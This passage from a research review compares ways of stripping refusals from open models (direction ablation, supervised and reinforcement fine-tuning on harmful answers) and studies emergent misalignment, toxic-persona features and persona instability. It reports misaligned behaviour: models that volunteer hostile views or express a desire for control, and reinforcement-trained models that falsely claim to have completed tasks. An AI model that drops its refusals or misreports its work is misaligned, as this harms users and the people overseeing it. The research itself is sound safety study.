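This flaw weakens the main result less than one might expect. If the harmful examples made the jailbroken model volunteer more harm, a model that had only lost its refusals should volunteer even less. However, compliance training might also suppress volunteered harm. Examples in which the assistant does whatever the user asks could train the model to be deferential, and a deferential model would be unlikely to offer hostile opinions to a user who just says they are bored. An ablated model would not have had this training,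 so if it also volunteered little harm, deference would no longer be a plausible explanation for the jailbroken model's low rate.

Researchers could go further by ablating the insecure-code model as well. It still refuses most harmful requests, and the same mechanism might be blocking some harmful replies to innocent questions. Let h be the rate of volunteered harm in each version. The interaction between the training and the ablation is

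(h_insecure and ablated − h_insecure) − (h_ablated − h_original).

Suppose ablation raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 1% in the original model and from 20% to 28% in the insecure-code model. The interaction, which is the difference between these increases, would be (28 − 20) − (1 − 0) = 7 percentage points. An interaction near zero would justify treating the effects of ablation and insecure-code training as additive.

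Dubiński and colleagues report that emergently misaligned models in the original study scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, lower than the original model. Ablation also lowers TruthfulQA scores, so a drop cannot by itself identify harmful training in this experiment.

Researchers outside OpenAI also can't ablate GPT-4o, because ablation requires access to a model's activations or weights, which OpenAI does not release. The most misaligned open model in the original study was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen specialized for coding. It gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and about a third of all its answers were incoherent, so an ablated copy would have been a baseline for a small and noisy effect.

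### Cleaner models and the features inside them

Later researchers built better "model organisms", a biology term for simple systems that make a phenomenon easier to study. They replaced insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. In results that Wang and colleagues summarize, open models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent in 99% of cases. Because the models were so coherent, general damage is a poor explanation for the harm. However, they are weaker evidence of a broad disposition than the insecure-code models, because bad advice is more similar to harmful answers to open-ended questions than flawed Python is to hostile opinions.

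Wang and colleagues looked for the internal change behind such behavior in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features, chosen here from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction in the activation space. They found the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, then added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers. They kept the ten with the strongest effects.

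The strongest feature was one that Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", because in ordinary text it responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who are more likely than a helpful assistant to give it, along with everything else those characters tend to say. Losing refusals is apparently not necessary for this, since a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse became misaligned in much the same way.

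This is the best evidence that volunteered harm reflects a change of character rather than separate mistakes. It supports learned intent in the limited sense of a disposition that spreads beyond the training topic. But several of the ten features concern sarcasm or satire rather than malice, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. The insecure-code models differed in being more likely to express a desire for control and less likely to give incorrect answers. A single misalignment score would combine hostility with satire, so a comparison with an ablated model should report different kinds of volunteered harm separately.

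The toxic-persona feature can also reveal a change before the answers do, since its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. After retraining on 120 examples of secure code, an emergently misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Retraining on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Given the results on hidden triggers, I would be cautious about concluding that such retraining removes the disposition.

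Fine-tuning weakens some features as well as strengthening others. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature that weakened most is normally most active at the marker that begins each of the assistant's replies, and is associated with clear, practical explanation. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested, without making the answers incoherent.

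Suppressing the helpful-assistant features in the original GPT-4o had a much weaker effect. Many of the features that could best realign a misaligned model had only a limited ability to misalign an aligned one. OpenAI therefore treats these features as protective, and the toxic persona and related features as active drivers of harm. Ablation only removes something from a model. If removing a protective feature rarely produces volunteered harm, an ablated model may volunteer little even if refusal normally offers some protection. That low rate would not rule out that losing refusal contributes more in a model that has also acquired a toxic persona. Testing this would require ablating the harmfully trained model.

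### A darker character or a less stable one

A model could also produce harmful content unprompted because it has become worse at keeping the characters it plays distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests this possibility with two measures. The researchers asked models to play 100 characters and, as each one, to answer each of 30 questions about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

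Let μ_pq be the average answer of character p to question q, and let σ_pq be the standard deviation of the repeated answers. The two measures are

S = average over questions of the standard deviation of μ_pq across characters,

R = 1 / (average of σ_pq over all characters and questions).

Susceptibility, S, measures how much the characters differ. If two characters average 2 and 4 on a question, their standard deviation is 1, and it rises to 2.5 if their averages move to 0 and 5. Robustness, R, measures how consistently the model plays each character. When the typical variation between repeated answers grows from 0.1 to 0.4 points, R falls from 10 to 2.5.

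Across four model families, training on insecure code raised S by 70% on average and lowered R by 75%. Training on secure code lowered R by 60%, so most of the loss of consistency seems to come from fine-tuning in general. The insecure-code version had a higher S than the secure-code version in every family, so the rise in S is more specific to harmful training. Answers also moved toward the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

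The researchers checked whether the models had simply become less capable. None of the four families showed a detectable loss on MMLU. In a separate test of instruction following, the insecure-code GPT-4o looked up numbers in a table correctly 300 times out of 300. But the changes depend on the dataset. Training on bad medical, financial and sports advice raised S by only 4% to 16% in two Qwen models, although the training settings also differed.

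The most informative result about intent is that most of the insecure-code models, when answering as themselves rather than as a character, rated nearly all moral concerns highly, including care and fairness. The original models rated care and fairness lower when the researchers asked them to play toxic characters, so a model that had simply adopted a hostile character should have done the same. The insecure-code models seem to have lost some of the distinctions between characters, though they may also have shifted toward a darker one. Some of the harm they volunteered may therefore come from an unstable persona that sometimes produces hostile text, which is weaker evidence of intent than a stable character with consistent values.

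### How the format of the data changes the result

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that volunteered harm appears on prompts close to the fine-tuning data. The study measured this closeness for 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts drew the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harm always decreased with distance. Before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07.

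The researchers then changed the format of datasets but kept their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a Python function that returned the same advice. Data formatted as code produced less misalignment than data formatted as advice, with an average difference of 52.5%. The format of the examples, rather than how harmful they were, may therefore explain some of the gap between the early insecure-code models and the later model organisms. An ablated model cannot correct for this, so the benign control has to use the same format as the harmful data.

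Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned models' harmful answers were concentrated on questions similar to the training data, while the instructed models showed no consistent relation between harm and distance from that data. The researchers take this as evidence against a general evil persona. Their measurements are noisy, since the automatic grader's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. Still, the pattern makes it harder to treat volunteered harm as a signature of intent, because a disposition that fades as questions become less like the training data may be better described as learned behavior spreading to similar prompts.

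Li and colleagues computed misalignment directions for copies of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on different datasets. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.28%. These results count against earlier work suggesting that emergently misaligned models share a single misalignment direction, which would have made misalignment resemble refusal.

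## Three ways of removing refusal compared at equal harmful compliance

The insecure-code experiments included no ablated model. Kabir and Tiganj made the missing comparison on two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They removed refusal from copies of each model in three ways: ablation, supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers. They then tested what else had changed in each copy.

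*Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* contains detailed benchmark scores. Its revision, *Behind Harmful Compliance*, adds stricter tests of harmful answers and a test of false claims. Some results for Llama differ between the two versions, and one of these differences affects a main conclusion.

### What each method could teach a model

Of the three methods, only supervised fine-tuning gives the model harmful answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model is given only harmful requests and writes its own answers, which a second language model rewards according to how seriously they break a safety policy.

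Comparing the reinforcement-trained model with the ablated one should therefore show what the reward for harm added. Comparing the supervised model with the reinforcement-trained one should show what imitating outside text added, but the result also reflects every other difference between the two training procedures.

GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most harmful. The original Qwen averaged 1.04 on one set and 1.60 on the other, while its three altered copies scored between 4.59 and 4.98. The altered Llama models scored about 4.6 to 5.0.

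Compliance also spread beyond the subjects used in training. Kabir and Tiganj rewarded some copies for harmful answers in only one category, such as deception or violence, and tested them on 16 categories. The average score was still about 4.6, and scores were only slightly higher in the trained category. Privacy was the main exception. Refusals on different subjects may share much of one mechanism, as Joad and colleagues' steering experiments suggested. That would be a simpler explanation for the spread than emergent misalignment, since every test prompt asked for something harmful.

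### How equal the compliance was

When every model scores close to 5, the scale can hide large differences in how useful the harmful answers are. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu et al., 2024) points out that an answer can break a safety policy and still be useless to someone with harmful aims, because it contradicts the request, strays off topic, is factually wrong or makes no sense. The paper's benchmark, BabyBLUE, first checks whether an answer is harmful in the ordinary sense, then whether it is coherent and relevant, and finally whether its content is correct or would work. Answers that pass all three checks are classed as verified harmful successes.

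In the revised paper, Llama's success rate on requests pooled from HarmBench and BabyBLUE was 0.776 after ablation and 0.460 after supervised harmful training. The model trained on harmful answers was therefore less effective at giving them, which general damage would predict but learned intent does not.

The test may favor ablation slightly, because Kabir and Tiganj computed the refusal direction partly from HarmBench requests, while neither trained model's training data included them. A single direction can store very little about particular requests, so this advantage probably explains little of the gap.

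Measured harmful compliance also depends on the grader. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), one classifier labeled 75.1% of ablated models' non-refusals harmful, and another labeled 55.8% harmful. Rates can also differ between ablations of the same model. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested two ablated copies of one model on HarmBench and found harmful compliance of 55.5% in one and 82.5% in the other.

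For separating non-refusal from learned harm, matching the models' willingness to answer matters more than matching the usefulness of their answers. Kabir and Tiganj's models are nearly equal in willingness. However, their success rates differ, so the supervised Llama model may do badly on other tests simply because it is a worse model.

### The cost in general ability

The scores below are percentages from the earlier version of the paper. HellaSwag measures whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a short scene, IFEval whether it follows instructions, and HumanEval whether it can write short programs that pass tests. ToxiGen measures whether it can judge if statements about social groups are hateful.

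| Version | HellaSwag | IFEval | HumanEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 65.7 | 68.9 | 85.4 | 71.3 | 62.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen, ablated | 65.3 | 69.5 | 84.8 | 69.4 | 60.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen, reinforcement | 71.7 | 66.8 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 60.0 | 82.9 |
| Qwen, supervised | 57.4 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 9.1 | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| Llama, original | 71.7 | 60.3 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 55.0 | 84.9 |
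| Llama, ablated | 72.0 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 84.2 | 50.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama, reinforcement | 65.4 | 60.9 | 68.9 | 81.5 | 45.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama, supervised | 49.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 41.4 | 43.2 |

Ablation and reinforcement learning left most abilities nearly intact. After supervised training, Llama could solve almost no school math problems and none of the programming tasks. Its GSM8K score in the revised version is 2.4, which is still a collapse. Wrong arithmetic serves no harmful aim, so this part of the change is damage rather than a sign of harmful intent.

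The damage makes the model's other errors hard to interpret, because errors that tend toward harm suggest intent only if the model still reasons well. Supervised Qwen is somewhat less damaged, but it also lost more than half of its programming score and most of its mathematics score.

### What a subtraction on TruthfulQA can establish

Qwen's TruthfulQA scores are the simplest case for using ablation as a baseline. The original scored 62.9, the ablated copy 60.2 and the supervised copy 45.9, which gives

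62.9 − 45.9 = (62.9 − 60.2) + (60.2 − 45.9), or 17.0 = 2.7 + 14.3.

It is tempting to conclude that losing refusal cost 2.7 points and learning from harmful answers cost 14.3. Neither attribution is safe.

The ablated model never trained on a harmful answer, so its 2.7-point drop cannot reflect learned falsehoods. The drop may come from the loss of refusal itself, from the loss of something else the model encoded along the deleted direction, or partly from chance. If each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions is scored right or wrong, a score near 63% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, although comparing models on the same questions reduces the error in their difference. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because every model that Arditi and colleagues ablated also lost accuracy on this benchmark. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*,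 ablation lowered another model's TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points, while its MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval scores changed by at most one point.

The 14.3-point gap includes every effect of supervised training beyond those of ablation. Part of it may be a learned tendency to give false answers, and part is probably the same damage that ruined the model's mathematics. It also includes any interaction between the loss of refusal and the training data.

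*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) found that TruthfulQA contains incorrect reference answers and is saturated because its questions have entered training data. Incorrect reference answers affect every version of a model, so much of that error should cancel when one version's score is subtracted from another's. The effect of memorization may not cancel, because if the original Qwen memorized some of the correct choices, any training that disturbs its memory will lower the score, which will look like a loss of truthfulness.

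### Damage from harmless training

Kabir and Tiganj compared only the original model and the three altered versions. Without a control trained on harmless data, their comparison can't show how much of the 14.3 points came from training itself. Research on harmless fine-tuning gives some idea of what a control might have shown.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. They used supervised training throughout, but some runs changed the model in larger steps than others. An aggressive run and a gentle one reached almost the same accuracy on the new task, 67.4% and 66.3%. The aggressive run lowered TruthfulQA from 47.9 to 36.1, and the gentle run lowered it only to 45.7. (The original's score is lower than in Kabir and Tiganj's experiment, probably because of a different scoring rule.)

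Harmless training therefore lowered the same model's score by 2.1 to 11.8 points. If those figures carried over, the harmful content would account for 5.2 to 14.9 of the 17.0 points Qwen lost, and that share would still include the effect of lost refusal. The range is only illustrative because the tasks and scoring differ, but it is too wide to support a confident estimate of learned harm.

Llama is sensitive in the same way. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions, an aggressive run lowered its average on other skills by 33 points. With gentler training, the model learned more and that average rose by about half a point. In their Qwen experiments, most of the loss from aggressive training fell on tasks that required writing, such as a program or a worked solution. At the most aggressive setting, scores on those tasks dropped by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to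 8 for tasks with fixed answer choices. The supervised models in the harmful experiment show a similar pattern. Qwen lost 62.2 points on GSM8K but only 8.3 on HellaSwag.

The good condition of the reinforcement-trained models also has an explanation that does not involve harm. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged at levels of success where supervised training had damaged them. The amount of forgetting followed how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original's, which the researchers measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

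KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y) / π(y)],

where π₀ and π are the original and trained models' probabilities for each answer y.

Suppose the original model gives one correct wording with probability 0.4, another correct wording with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct wordings, and might change the probabilities to 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. Supervised training on examples of the rarer wording might change them to 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Both models are now right 90% of the time, but the divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.51 after reinforcement learning and 1.15 after supervised training. It is larger after supervised training because that also moved probability from the original model's more common correct wording to the rarer one.

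The same should hold for harmful training. Reinforcement learning favors compliant answers the model could already write, while supervised training moves the model toward answers from another source. Joshi and colleagues dispute that supervised training must do more damage, because careful tuning removed most of the damage in their experiments. Either way, how the models were trained could explain much of the difference between the two harmful arms, even if both models learned the same things about harm.

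Llama's drop in TruthfulQA after reinforcement training is harder to explain as damage. The reinforcement-trained version scored 45.0, 10.0 points below the original and 5.8 below the ablated copy, although its programming and instruction-following scores did not fall and its GSM8K score fell by only 3.1. It also dropped from 64.1 to 49.1 on BBQ, a test of social bias, while the ablated copy scored 62.1. A loss of truthfulness with little loss of capability fits learned harm better than a loss of arithmetic ability does. But the pattern does not appear in Qwen, whose reinforcement-trained and ablated copies scored 60.0 and 60.2 on TruthfulQA.

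Kabir and Tiganj ran each kind of training with a single random seed, so a repeat of the Llama run might give a smaller gap. They also did not fully match the two kinds of harmful training.

### Whether the models still recognize harm

Kabir and Tiganj used what they call a self-audit to find out whether a compliant model still judges a request to be harmful. They showed each model a harmful request, told it not to answer, and asked how far the request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. They took the model's judgment from the probabilities it assigned to the answer labels, so a badly formatted reply could not affect the result.

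The reinforcement-trained models judged the requests about as severely as the original models did, but complied with them when asked directly. Both supervised models' judgments collapsed. The ablated Llama's judgments stayed close to the original's, while the ablated Qwen lost part of its ability to identify harm.

The reinforcement-trained models are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Despite its harmful training, the reinforcement-trained Qwen kept more of its moral judgment on this test than the ablated Qwen did.

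The two ablated models also differed on ToxiGen, where ablation lowered Qwen's accuracy at identifying hateful statements by 15.0 points and Llama's by only 1.9. The direction deleted from Qwen probably carried some information about harm as well as refusal.

This off-target effect distorts the baseline. Supervised training lowered Qwen's ToxiGen score by 24.7 points in total, but subtracting the ablated model's loss leaves only 9.7. The same subtraction for Llama leaves 39.8 of 41.7 points. The supervised Qwen may have lost as much from its training data as the 24.7 points suggest, with the impure baseline hiding more than half of it. (The Llama figure has its own problem. A score of 43.2 on a yes-or-no task is worse than a coin flip, which would fit a model that gives nearly the same answer every time.)

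Two of the five parts of ETHICS, a set of moral judgment tasks, provide little evidence. On justice and deontology, most versions of the models, including the originals, scored near 50%, which is no better than guessing. On commonsense morality, ablation lowered both models' scores by about four points. Reinforcement learning left Qwen's score unchanged but lowered Llama's by 8.7 points, and supervised training brought both models close to 50%.

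The self-audit has two weaknesses. It used only harmful requests, so a model that called every request dangerous would score as well as one that could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. General damage to the model could also look like a loss of moral judgment. On a scale from 1 to 10, a damaged model that gave each label equal probability would average 5.5, far below a model that consistently recognizes harm. Adding harmless requests would help with both problems, since both kinds of model would rate a cake recipe and a violent request about the same.

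### A prompt to reflect on safety

If a model still recognizes harm, a reminder might make it act on that knowledge. Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse, and only then to answer. In the earlier version of the paper, this reduced harmfulness from 4.99 to 1.53 for the reinforcement-trained Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 for the reinforcement-trained Llama. Harmfulness barely changed for the supervised models, falling from 4.54 to 4.29 for Qwen and from 4.83 to 4.78 for Llama. It fell moderately for the ablated Qwen and more for the ablated Llama.

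These results led to the conclusion that reinforcement learning leaves a model's safety knowledge available while supervised training destroys it. The revised version keeps this conclusion, but its Llama scores no longer support it. The scores fall from 5.0 to 2.7 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 for the supervised model, so the supervised model responded at least as strongly.

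The supervised Llama's score after reflection was 4.8 in one version of the paper and 2.5 in the other. Whether the change came from a new training run or a new test, a result that varies this much can't support a general claim about supervised harmful training. The claim may still hold for Qwen.

The test also measures both safety knowledge and instruction-following. The added instruction practically suggests a refusal, so a model that follows instructions well is more likely to refuse. Both supervised models scored below 25 on IFEval, so weak responses from them could reflect poor instruction-following. A damaged model might also produce a less harmful answer because the longer prompt confused it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count explicit refusals separately from other answers that scored low for harm.

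The ablated models became less harmful when prompted to reflect, even without the refusal direction. Ablation therefore leaves some routes to a safe answer, and an ablated baseline model that behaves well on an unusual prompt may be using one of them.

### Personality questionnaires

Kabir and Tiganj also gave the models questionnaires from PERSIST, a collection that Tosato, Helbling and colleagues built to test how stable models' answers to them are (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, 2025). The collection includes the Big Five Inventory, which measures traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Both come in standard form and in versions adapted to language models.

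Supervised training changed the average scores the most in both model families. The reinforcement-trained Qwen scored close to the original on the Big Five but differed more on the dark traits. In Llama, reinforcement learning also changed the dark-trait scores noticeably, and the ablated copy stayed closer to the original on the Big Five.

If rewarding a model for harmful answers teaches it harmful intent, its dark-trait scores should rise. The evidence for learned intent would be stronger if ablation did not also raise them. But damage to a model could produce a similar rise. People and chat models usually disagree with callous statements, so a damaged model that picked answers at random on a scale from 1 to 5 would average closer to 3 and appear more callous without having adopted any attitude. This objection applies mainly to the supervised models, since the reinforcement-trained ones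 remained capable.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note in *Personality Without Persons?* that these inventories were developed and validated for humans, and that it is unclear whether they apply to language models. Tosato and colleagues found persistent instability across more than two million responses from 25 open models. With only one trained copy per method, a moderate shift in a questionnaire average is weak evidence that the persona changed.

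### Comparing the models internally

Kabir and Tiganj measured how similar each altered model's activations were to the original's, using two methods. The first, centered kernel alignment, begins with a table for each model, in which each row holds the activations for one prompt. After subtracting each column's average, it computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y are the two tables and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 for tables that differ only by rotation or overall scale. With one activation per prompt and three prompts, X = (1, 0, −1) and Y = (2, 0, −2) give 1, while X = (1, 0, −1) and Y = (1, −2, 1) give 0. The other method, representational similarity analysis, computes how far apart each pair of prompts is within each model and then compares the two sets of distances.

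On harmful prompts, the reinforcement-trained models were closest to the originals by both methods, with most of the difference in later layers. The supervised models changed most, across all layers. Ablated Qwen resembled the reinforcement-trained copy but differed more in deeper layers, while ablated Llama began to diverge at much earlier layers.

The similarity scores are consistent with the capability results, but they do not show what changed, since a model that can no longer do arithmetic will also have unusual activations. Surprisingly, although ablation edits only one direction, it moved the activations further from the original than reinforcement learning did, so an ablated model is not necessarily the version closest to the original.

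### Restoring the refusal direction

A more specific test asks whether refusals return when researchers restore the missing signal. For each harmful request, Kabir and Tiganj measured how far the activation extended along the refusal direction r in the original model and in the altered one. They then changed the altered activation h to

h′ = h + λ(α_original − α)r,

where α = r·h and λ sets the strength of the repair. With λ = 1, the altered activation extends exactly as far along r as the original did, and nothing else about it changes.

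The earlier two-dimensional example, with r = (0.6, 0.8), shows what this can repair. The original activation (2, 1) extends 2 units along r, and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which extends 0. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) restores (2, 1). Suppose instead that fine-tuning had changed the activation to (3, −1), which extends 1 unit along r. The repair adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (3.6, −0.2). This matches the original's 2 units along r but still differs from (2, 1) in the direction perpendicular to r.

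In both families, restoring the direction strongly repaired refusal in the ablated models, partly repaired it in the reinforcement-trained ones and had almost no effect on the supervised ones. The researchers tried several layers and strengths and reported the best result for each model. The failure with the supervised models is more convincing because no setting they tried worked. They also tested random directions to check that any recovery was specific to the refusal direction.

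Recovery after ablation is almost guaranteed because the repair restores what the edit removed, so it is mainly useful as a check that the method works. The reinforcement-trained models are more informative because they complied with harmful requests despite keeping much more of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests along r than the supervised models did. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed how later parts of the network use this difference.

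This complicates using an ablated model as a stand-in for non-refusal. Removing the signal and learning to act against it produce similar compliance scores on direct requests, but for different reasons, and they could have different effects elsewhere. A model that retains the signal may still respond to it when a prompt mentions safety, as the reinforcement-trained Qwen did, while a fully ablated model has to rely on other cues.

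The supervised models probably changed in too many places for one direction to restore refusal. Damage might also have made them less able to refuse, but they could still write answers that scored as highly harmful, so incoherence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### False claims of having completed a task

In the revised paper, the reinforcement-trained model kept its judgments about harm but claimed to have done tasks it could not do. This is a different kind of failure from the supervised model's. Such a claim is false whether or not the task is harmful, and a model can make it while reasoning well about safety.

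The training signal could plausibly explain this. A grader given only text can reward an answer for appearing to carry out a request, but it cannot reward an honest admission that the request can't be carried out. A model trained on such rewards could learn never to decline, for any reason, and this habit of false compliance need not involve malice toward the user.

Losing refusals might cause some of this without any harmful training. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of impossible tasks share internal features with refusals of harmful ones. Researchers should therefore give the ablated model the same impossible tasks, and count as learned only the amount by which the harmfully trained model's rate exceeds the ablated model's. They can also test the tendency on harmless material. Bang and colleagues ask models about invented animals, medicines and businesses, and measure how often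 the models supply information about them, which they call the false acceptance rate.

Harmful training therefore has no single signature in these experiments. A test for lost harm judgments would flag the supervised models but miss the reinforcement-trained ones. It would also partly flag the ablated Qwen, which was never trained on harmful answers. A test for lost mathematical ability would flag only the supervised models, for a reason that may have little to do with harm. False claims of completion reveal a problem in a reinforcement-trained model that otherwise looks almost like the original without its refusals.

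## Answer quality after ablation and after harmful fine-tuning in six models

Kabir and Tiganj's supervised models gave much worse answers after training on harmful text, but there was no harmless control, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the harmful content. In a similar comparison, Halloran ablated one copy of each model and fine-tuned another on 5,000 examples, about 4,900 of them passages from books and only about 100 of them answers to harmful requests. The fine-tuned copies still became much worse than the ablated ones at ordinary tasks.

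The six models form three pairs, each with an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Two of the reasoning models are distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

Each cell in the table gives the percentages for the original model, the ablated copy and the fine-tuned copy, in that order. Refusals are measured on StrongREJECT. In TofuEval, the model summarizes what was said about one topic in a long city council discussion, and a summary counts as an error if it contains a claim that the transcript does not support. IFEval tests instruction following, and higher scores are better.

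| Model | Refusals | TruthfulQA errors | TofuEval errors | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 / 38.7 / 24.6 | 47.2 / 48.1 / 60.4 | 34.0 / 35.3 / 67.3 | 86.8 / 86.3 / 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 / 9.9 / 24.9 | 53.8 / 56.6 / 64.0 | 54.7 / 43.3 / 96.7 | 79.9 / 80.3 / 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 / 22.4 / 50.8 | 50.6 / 54.1 / 59.8 | 30.7 / 30.7 / 78.0 | 54.6 / 53.6 / 27.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.2 / 70.6 / 34.8 | 51.8 / 54.6 / 59.6 | 38.7 / 37.3 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 38.5 / 37.4 |
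| Llama-8B, distilled | 45.4 / 26.2 / 21.7 | 58.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 / 91.3 | 64.3 / 64.7 / 35.9 |
| Qwen-14B, distilled | 39.3 / 26.5 / 28.8 | 54.7 / 60.1 / 61.0 | 22.7 / 26.7 / 50.7 | 73.5 / 76.5 / 31.9 |

(The paper lists Qwen2.5-14B under the name of its base version, which may explain its low initial IFEval score.)

On average, TofuEval errors fell by 1.7 percentage points after ablation and rose by 41.2 after fine-tuning. The slight improvement after ablation comes from Llama-3.1-8B alone and, with 150 summarization tasks, could be due to chance. The increases after fine-tuning are far too large to be due to chance. TruthfulQA errors rose by 3.6 points after ablation and 8.9 after fine-tuning.

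Halloran also tested general helpfulness on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval. Scores fell by a relative average of 2.2% after ablation and 13.4% after fine-tuning. Nearly half of the drop after fine-tuning came from IFEval, where the fine-tuned models lost about 30 points on average and the ablated models gained half a point. On the other six benchmarks, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by an average of a little under 9%.

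Most of the ablated models were also more competent than their fine-tuned counterparts at the harmful tasks in the study.

### Ability that ablation keeps and fine-tuning overwrites

Halloran concludes that ablation removes a model's safety constraints and leaves its abilities largely in place. This is plausible because ablation does not train the model on new text, while fine-tuning changes weights that also support arithmetic, factual recall and instruction following. The training loss does not penalize the loss of those abilities if the training examples do not require them.

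The three instruction-tuned models fit this account very well, since ablation lowered their helpfulness by 0.6%, 0.0% and 0.3%. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* also checks longer written output, where ablation lowered translation quality by at most 0.09 points on a five-point scale.

The reasoning models fit this pattern less well. Ablation reduced helpfulness by 5.4% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 1.1% in the distilled Llama and 5.5% in the distilled Qwen. Halloran states that fine-tuning reduced helpfulness more than ablation did in every model, but his own scores contradict this for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which lost only 2.8% after fine-tuning. Ablation also lowered that model's accuracy on a set of easier science questions from 78.8% to 69.9%, yet it still refused most harmful requests.

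One possible reason is that Halloran relied on Arditi and colleagues' first-token check for side effects, which is especially weak when long reasoning follows that token.

### A training set made mostly of book passages

The passages come from a dataset that Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) built in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* by taking 1,000-character extracts from books and splitting each in two. The first part is the user's message and the second is the model's reply. A model trained on thousands of these pairs learns to continue whatever the user has written, at modest length and in the book's style.

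That habit alone could produce much of the damage. A model that continues its input instead of following instructions will fail IFEval. When asked to summarize a council transcript, it will invent things nobody said at the meeting, and the grader will count them as errors. This is a conjecture, because Halloran does not report what the faulty summaries looked like, but it does not depend on the training examples being harmful.

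Training a copy of each model only on book passages would test this, but the study did not do so. Its only benign training was done on the ablated models, using a large set of ordinary instructions and answers and much smaller training steps. This brought back some refusals without much effect on error rates or helpfulness. Benign training therefore does not always damage a model, but this result is little evidence about the effect of training on book passages.

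Halloran could easily have added the missing control, a mixture with no harmful examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), whose procedure Halloran follows, used the same passages and included such a mixture. Its results can't replace the missing control because it measured harmful behavior and did not test general ability.

The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 on only 10,000 book passages. On a set of harmful requests, the share of answers with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 0.8% to 34.4%. In most of the other cases, the model repeated the question or avoided giving harmful content. The researchers inferred that the training had made it less helpful as well as less safe. GPT-3.5 already complied with most of the requests, and after the same training its share of top-rated answers fell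 from 63.7% to 54.8%, which a general loss of helpfulness would explain.

Fine-tuning on other harmless data can have a similar effect on instruction following. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports large drops in IFEval scores in many benign fine-tuning runs. In one run, the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers fell from 1,721 characters to 572, and the paper suggests that shorter answers may satisfy fewer of the test's requirements.

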